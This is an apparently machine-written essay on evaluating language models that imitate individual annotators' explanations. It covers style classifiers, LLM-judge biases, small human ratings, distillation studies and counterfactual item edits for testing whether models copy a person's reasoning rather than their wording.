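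It is better to train the classifier to distinguish annotator 2's real batches from the model's imitations of annotator 2 than to identify which of four annotators a batch resembles. Gul and colleagues trained a separate classifier of this kind for each simulator they evaluated. In the example with modal words, such a classifier would tell the 80% model from the person about 97% of the time with batches of 20, and would do no better than guessing against a model with the correct 40%. It would detect both overshooting and undershooting, including in vocabulary that no one had thought to count.

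A penalty for overshooting can target known markers directly. Write $h$ for the person's rate of using a marker, $o$ for the other annotators' average and $m$ for the model's rate:

$$\text{overshoot} = \max\big(0,\; s\,(m - h)\big), \qquad s = \begin{cases} +1 & \text{if } h > o \\ -1 & \text{if } h < o \end{cases}$$

In the example, the 80% model has an overshoot of 0.4, while a model that uses modal words 30% of the time has none. *AffectGPT-RL* (2026) used a simpler penalty for a model that listed too many emotion words, reducing the reward only when an answer was longer than the human reference. That penalty wouldn't work for VariErr's annotator 3, whose explanations are unusually short, because a caricature of them would be even shorter.

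With 100 development explanations, an estimate of a true 40% rate has a standard error of about 5 percentage points. The penalty should therefore not apply to small overshoots, perhaps those below 10 points. It should also take the human rate from the annotator's training texts, so that the test texts remain untouched.

Diversity checks can detect a model that has settled on a few highly recognizable sentences. Chen and colleagues cite an improvement in the type-token ratio for Qwen3-4B on R2 as a sign that CAPO hadn't reduced variety there. But they calculate this ratio within each explanation, so it would look normal even if the model wrote the same sentence for every item, as long as the words within that sentence varied. Counting distinct explanations across items, or the word sequences they share, would reveal the repetition.

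*Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) used a repetition score of this kind for stories. The score rose from 11.51 to 13.58 after one form of reward training and fell to 7.52 after another. An imitation of an annotator should match that person's level of repetition rather than minimize it, because some people do repeat themselves. A faithful imitation of R2's annotator 1 should write "The same topic." about as often as that person did, and on the same kinds of question pairs.

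## Testing for the reasoning itself

Only evidence about individual items can show whether a model writes "The same topic." on the right question pairs. As such evidence, Chen and colleagues offer attributions by a language model, ratings by two people, and a few worked examples.

### The language-model judge

The table shows how often the judge, DeepSeek V4 Pro, matched a single response to the intended annotator rather than to one of the other three. Guessing would give 0.25.

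| Model and dataset | Profile and examples | SFT | CAPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, VariErr | 0.282 | 0.300 | 0.328 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, VariErr | 0.275 | 0.282 | 0.297 |
| Qwen3-4B, R2 | 0.510 | 0.512 | 0.560 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, R2 | 0.370 | 0.512 | 0.530 |

CAPO beats SFT in every row, but on VariErr its lead is only 11 of 400 outputs for Qwen3-4B and 6 for Llama-3.2-3B. The judge was inconsistent in the checkpoint comparison, and using its other score for Qwen3-4B on R2 (0.530) would shrink CAPO's lead there from 19 outputs to 7.

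Language models sometimes favor an option because of its position in a list. Chen and colleagues therefore had the judge attribute each of a selection of outputs four times, with the intended annotator in a different position each time. CAPO tied with or beat SFT in 14 of 16 comparisons and trailed by 0.01 to 0.02 in the other two, both on R2. For Llama-3.2-3B on VariErr, CAPO's average lead was 0.0475 (95% interval 0.0225 to 0.0750). Position therefore doesn't explain the lead. But the 16 comparisons are really four, each repeated in four orders, and they don't show what the judge responds to.

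The judge's prompt lists "label agreement, explanation meaning, reasoning style, wording, specificity, and annotation habits" as factors to consider. Wording and labels can therefore raise this score, as they can GC confidence.

Labels alone could have a large effect on a judge's accuracy. Suppose a model always predicts its target annotator's label, and a judge sees only that label and picks at random among the annotators who gave it. If three annotators chose neutral and one chose contradiction, the judge would be right a third of the time for each of the three neutral targets and always right for the fourth, or 50% on average. In general, its accuracy on an item would be the number of different labels divided by four. Based on how often pairs of annotators agree in the training data, that would average roughly 40% to 50% on VariErr and 60% to 80% on R2. The real models predict labels less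 well, but even the best scores in the table are below those ranges.

A simple control is to rescore only the items that all four annotators labeled the same way, where the label offers no clue. VariErr should have enough of these items, but R2 probably doesn't.

### Surface features that sway model judges

Wording is also a concern, because model judges don't always respond to it as people do. In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026), eight models judged whether replies on a Reddit forum had changed the original poster's view. Their judgments agreed only slightly with the posters' own records of which replies had done so (Cohen's kappa between 0.079 and 0.178). The models were more likely to judge that a poster had been persuaded when the post used more first-person wording (odds ratio 1.16), but such wording had no detectable association with whether posters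 said they were persuaded (0.99). The models also favored replies that shared more words with the post, whereas people were more often persuaded by replies with new vocabulary.

At least one apparent bias in that study is unconvincing. Lists and bullet points had nearly the same estimated effect on people (1.06) as on models (1.05). Only the model result was statistically significant, probably because the eight models supplied eight times as many judgments. The models agreed with one another much more than with people, so a second model judge might not be much of an independent check.

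Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, argue that researchers should correct a judge relative to human preferences instead of removing every surface influence. If people also value a feature, removing its influence could make the judge less like them. Their model treats the judge's underlying score $Z^l$ as a scaled version of the human score $Z^h$ plus an adjustment for features $X$, such as length:

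$$Z^l = \beta Z^h + \gamma^\top X$$

A modest number of human ratings is enough to estimate $\gamma$ and test whether it differs from zero. Applied to annotators, this test could show whether DeepSeek relies on length more than people do when both attribute the same outputs. But if people rely on length too, $\gamma$ could be zero even though neither responds to reasoning.

### What two human raters found

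Chen and colleagues also trained two people to rate outputs for 50 VariErr items. Each system had produced one output per item for each of the four annotators, so each rater made 200 decisions per system. The raters marked an output as making sense if it was coherent, grounded in the two sentences, compatible with the annotator's real explanation, and similar to that annotator's style and perspective.

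| | CAPO | SFT | Prompting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | 45.5% | 43.5% | 27.0% |
| Rater 2 | 46.0% | 45.5% | 45.0% |

Chen and colleagues emphasize that both raters ranked the systems in the same order, but CAPO's lead over SFT is only four decisions for rater 1 and one for rater 2. Two random rankings of three systems would match one time in six. Even if all 200 decisions were independent, each percentage would have a standard error of about 3.5 points, so these ratings give essentially no evidence that CAPO is better than SFT.

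The advantage of fine-tuning over prompting is also uncertain, because it is large for rater 1 and almost absent for rater 2. The two raters agreed on 82.8% of all decisions (a kappa of 0.65), but on only 78% of those about prompting. Perhaps rater 1 gave more weight to style, since prompted outputs match the annotators' markers much less closely. The ratings can't show whether rater 1 did, because each yes-or-no answer covers both style and reasoning. Separate questions about the evidence, the inference and the wording would have been more informative.

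The 46% rate is also hard to interpret because the raters didn't judge any human explanations in the same way. The annotator's own explanation can't serve as the baseline, because the raters used it as the reference, but another annotator's explanation for the same item and label could. If raters accepted 46% of those explanations too, the imitations would be no closer to their targets than another annotator's explanations are.

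### A favorable example

In one of the examples that Chen and colleagues present, the premise is "He's a bad lot" and the hypothesis is "He's a dishonest person." The three explanations were:

| Source | Explanation |
|---|---|
| Annotator | "Bad people can be both honest and dishonest." |
| SFT | "He can be a dishonest person, but he can also be a good person." |
| CAPO | "He's a bad lot, but he can be honest or dishonest." |

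The CAPO output says in different words what the annotator said, that being bad doesn't settle whether someone is honest. The SFT output misses this point, since the premise already rules out the person being good. Surface markers don't explain the difference, and the SFT output is slightly closer to the annotator's rate of modal words.

An imitation of reasoning should produce this kind of match. But the example omits the other three annotators' explanations. If they made the same point, CAPO may have improved how the model interprets the item without bringing it closer to this annotator in particular.

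The other VariErr example is less favorable on a close reading. The speaker in the premise guesses that history repeats itself, and the hypothesis is that the speaker truly thinks the prior situation shows this. The annotator's objection was that the context doesn't specify what shows it, while the objection in CAPO's output was that the context doesn't mention what the speaker truly thinks. Both explanations cite missing information, but they differ on what is missing.

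Chen and colleagues present four examples, two from each dataset, and all four favor CAPO. They don't explain how they chose these examples from the 400 outputs that each method produced per model and dataset. Selected examples can show that something happens at least once and help researchers decide what to look for, but estimating how often it happens requires a random sample. If 30 of 50 randomly chosen outputs cited the annotator's evidence, the 95% interval for the true rate would run from about 46% to 74%.

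### Copying the form of reasoning

Research on reasoning models gives another reason to look beyond a few good examples. In distillation, a smaller model learns to imitate a stronger model's written reasoning, much as the annotator models learn to imitate a person's explanations. In *Style over Substance*, Lippmann and Yang (2025) trained models on real reasoning texts and on synthetic ones built to copy their stylistic patterns. Both led to comparable performance, and performance improved even when the researchers altered the synthetic texts to reach wrong answers.

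Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?*, compared the length of models' reasoning with how long people took on the same problems. The average correlation was 0.64 for the teacher, DeepSeek-R1, 0.34 for six models distilled from it, and 0.53 for comparable models without the distillation. The distilled models' overall distribution of reasoning lengths resembled the teacher's, but they often wrote at length on different problems. Across individual problems, their pattern of lengths correlated with the teacher's at only 0.32. An annotator model could fail in the same way without feature KL detecting it.

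However, these models averaged 90.0% accuracy, compared with 85.7% for the models without distillation, so they had learned something useful. Reasoning length is also only one aspect of how a model approaches a problem.

Training on wrong answers can also teach more than style. *Shape of Thought* (2025) reports similar gains from reasoning texts that all end in a wrong answer, and suggests two explanations. One is that many of the texts still contain valid steps. The other is that a model learns more easily from model-written text because it resembles the model's own. Paraphrasing human-written reasoning with a language model made it more effective for training, which supports the second explanation.

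Words that look like mannerisms may have a function. *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) found that "wait" and "maybe" were common in a distilled model's solutions and almost absent from those of a model trained by reinforcement learning alone. The distilled model might be exploring alternatives more actively when it uses these words, much as annotator 2 sometimes uses "could" to keep a question open.

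Unlike these reasoning models, the annotator models write the label before the explanation, so even a good explanation can't have influenced the label. A test of imitated reasoning should check both whether the explanation gives the person's reason and whether the model's decisions follow the person's standard.

### Coding the type of inference

Classifying the inferences in the explanations is the most direct way to examine them. The *LiTEx* taxonomy, which Hong and colleagues applied to VariErr, has eight categories. Six concern the text itself: coreference (what a word refers to), syntax, semantics, pragmatics, absence of mention and logical conflict. The other two, factual and inferential knowledge, draw on background knowledge. In the data the taxonomy was developed for, 61.2% of 1,002 items had explanations from more than one category, even though the explanations for each item supported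 the same label.

A researcher would mix human and generated explanations that have the same label, hide their sources, and have two people code them. Rewriting the explanations in neutral wording first would make it harder for coders to rely on phrases like "not clear whether". The coders should record both the category of each explanation and the evidence it uses. If they recorded only the category, the two objections in the history example would count as a match, since both would probably fall under absence of mention.

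Comparing each annotator's category shares with the model's is a reasonable start, but a model could match those shares on the wrong items. If a model pointed to missing information as often as annotator 0 does (44%) but on random items, the two would agree on whether to point to it for 51% of items (0.44² + 0.56²). Agreement has to be clearly higher than that to count as item-level imitation.

The model's category also has to match annotator 0's more often than it matches those of other annotators who gave the same label to the same item. If it matches all of them equally often, the model has probably learned how people tend to explain that item rather than how annotator 0 does.

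### One reason in another person's voice

Rewriting every text in one style, described earlier as a way to remove markers before retraining, can also make attribution a better test. A judge would see a generated explanation and the four human ones, all rewritten, and decide which human gave the same reason. If the test used only items on which the annotators chose the same label, the judge couldn't use the label as a clue.

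The prompts in *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024), a study of model judges, are a useful starting point. They instruct a model to change only the style and leave factual errors uncorrected, which matters because annotators' mistakes are part of their reasoning. One prompt instructs the model to use as few different words as possible, which would suppress favorite vocabulary as well as the 20 countable markers.

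Swapping voices would test whether the classifier responds mainly to wording or to reasoning. *Large Reasoning Models Struggle to Transfer Parametric Knowledge Across Scripts* (2026) uses a prompt that rewrites one model's reasoning in another model's voice while keeping the logic and final answer. A researcher could similarly rewrite annotator 0's reasons in annotator 1's wording, then give batches of the results to the group classifier. If the classifier assigned them to annotator 1, it would be responding mainly to wording. If it assigned them to annotator 0, it would be responding to the reasons or the labels. Giving both annotators' batches the same mix of labels would help distinguish between those two explanations.

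Some swaps won't work, because rewriting annotator 0's text in annotator 3's terse voice would lose most of the reasons. People would also need to check a sample, since models don't always follow such instructions. For this reason, one model in the cross-script study needed a differently worded prompt.

### Editing the item

A model's explanation can sound right without reflecting how the model decides. *The Emperor's New Reasoning*, by Yang, Huang and colleagues, describes a related problem in mathematics, where small changes to the input can disrupt models that seemed to have learned to reason. To test models that imitate individual annotators, a researcher could edit an item so that two annotators' ways of reasoning lead to different labels, then check whether each model chooses the label its own annotator's reasoning leads to.

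Suppose annotator A goes strictly by what the text states and chooses neutral more often overall, while annotator B uses everyday knowledge. The test needs both edits that should make A choose neutral and B choose entailment, and edits for which the same difference in reasoning predicts the opposite labels. With only the first kind, a model could pass by favoring neutral whenever it imitates A.

| | Clue edit | Source edit |
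|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis | It was raining. | The shop is open at 3 a.m. |
| Original premise | It was raining when Maria came in. | The shop is open all night. |
| Edited premise | Maria came in soaked and shook out her umbrella. | The sign on the shop says it is open all night. |
| A's label after the edit | Neutral, because the text doesn't mention rain | Entailment, because the sign states it |
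| B's label after the edit | Entailment, because rain is the obvious cause | Neutral, because signs can be out of date |

Both annotators should choose entailment for the original premises. The full test might go as follows:

1. Write down each annotator's standard of proof from past explanations, before looking at any model outputs.
2. Write about 50 items of each kind on varied topics. The source might be a brochure, a rumor or a weather forecast instead of a sign.
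3. Have the annotators label the original and edited items, and keep those on which they behave as predicted. Without this step, the test would measure whether the model agrees with the researcher's theory of the annotators.
4. Have the models for A and B label the same items.
5. Compare how often each model chooses neutral after the two kinds of edit.

The next table gives illustrative results for three imitators. The marker copier writes explanations in the right style but labels items the same way for everyone. The label-prior copier tends to label doubtful items neutral when imitating A, who chooses neutral more often. The reasoning copier applies each person's standard, with some errors.

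| Share of neutral labels | Clue edit, A | Clue edit, B | Source edit, A | Source edit, B | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marker copier | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| Label-prior copier | 60% | 40% | 60% | 40% | 0 |
| Reasoning copier | 90% | 10% | 10% | 90% | 80 |

Write $A_1$ and $B_1$ for the two models' percentages of neutral labels after the clue edits, and $A_2$ and $B_2$ for their percentages after the source edits. The score is

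$$S = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(A_1 - B_1) - (A_2 - B_2)\big]$$

A general preference for neutral cancels out because it affects both kinds of edit equally. Markers in the explanations can't affect the score, which uses only the labels. With 50 items of each kind, the standard error is at most about 7 percentage points, so even a score of 20 would be fairly good evidence that the model had learned something about how the two people decide.

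A low score would be harder to interpret if the models also failed on the original items, which is a real possibility for small models given how often Llama-3.2-3B missed the annotators' VariErr labels. A high score wouldn't show that the explanations were right, so someone would still have to check whether the explanations from A's model mention the missing rain and those from B's mention the umbrella.

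Qian, Tsai and colleagues (2025), in *To Mask or to Mirror*, used a similar approach with groups. They randomly assigned 748 people, in groups of four, to elect a leader with either their names and genders visible or animal aliases in their place, then ran the same election with matched groups of language models. They compared who won and measured mistakes by how far each elected leader fell short of the group's best candidate. With identities visible, Gemini's groups made mistakes much like the human groups', while Claude's chose better leaders but matched the human choices less often. An annotator model should likewise reproduce the person's questionable decisions, so a model that labels every edited item more sensibly than annotator B does is a worse imitation of B.

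### Asking people who know the writer

Chen and colleagues suggest that people who know an annotator could provide a stronger test of recognizability, but left this for future work because of consent and privacy concerns. *IMPersona* (Shi, Jimenez and colleagues, 2025) ran such a test with 12 impersonated people and 114 participants who knew them. After three minutes of chat, participants decided whether they had been talking to the person or to an AI.

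The best system, a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B with a memory of the person's past, passed as the real person in 44% of conversations, compared with 71% for the real people and 25% for the best prompted model. Without the memory, the fine-tuned model still passed in 42%, so most of its success probably came from learning how the person writes.

Judges who know the person are more discerning. In *Individual Turing Test* (Guo, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), seven friends of a volunteer and five strangers ranked the volunteer's real replies among simulated ones. The friends put the real reply first more often than any simulated one. The strangers, who had only a basic profile, preferred one simulation's replies. Fine-tuning helped most with everyday chat, while retrieving past messages helped more with questions about opinions. The study covers only one volunteer, but it suggests that a fine-tuned model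 can sound like someone without learning what that person thinks.

Acquaintances don't necessarily pay attention to reasoning, however. In *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026), groups of three friends played a game in which one friend tried to tell the second from the third, who was impersonating the second. The guesser was right in 17 of 30 rounds, which is consistent with chance. In interviews afterwards, most groups mentioned word choice, habits such as typos and emojis, and signs of diligence or sociability. They rarely mentioned values or preferences. Recognition by friends would therefore be better evidence of imitated reasoning if the friends saw explanations that had all been rewritten in the same style.

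For annotation, the best judge may be the annotator. A researcher could have annotator 2 label a new item, then choose among several rewritten explanations for that label, including one from annotator 2's model and others from other annotators' models. The researcher should ask which reason annotator 2 would have given, not which ones make sense, because people can find many reasons sensible that they would never have thought of themselves.
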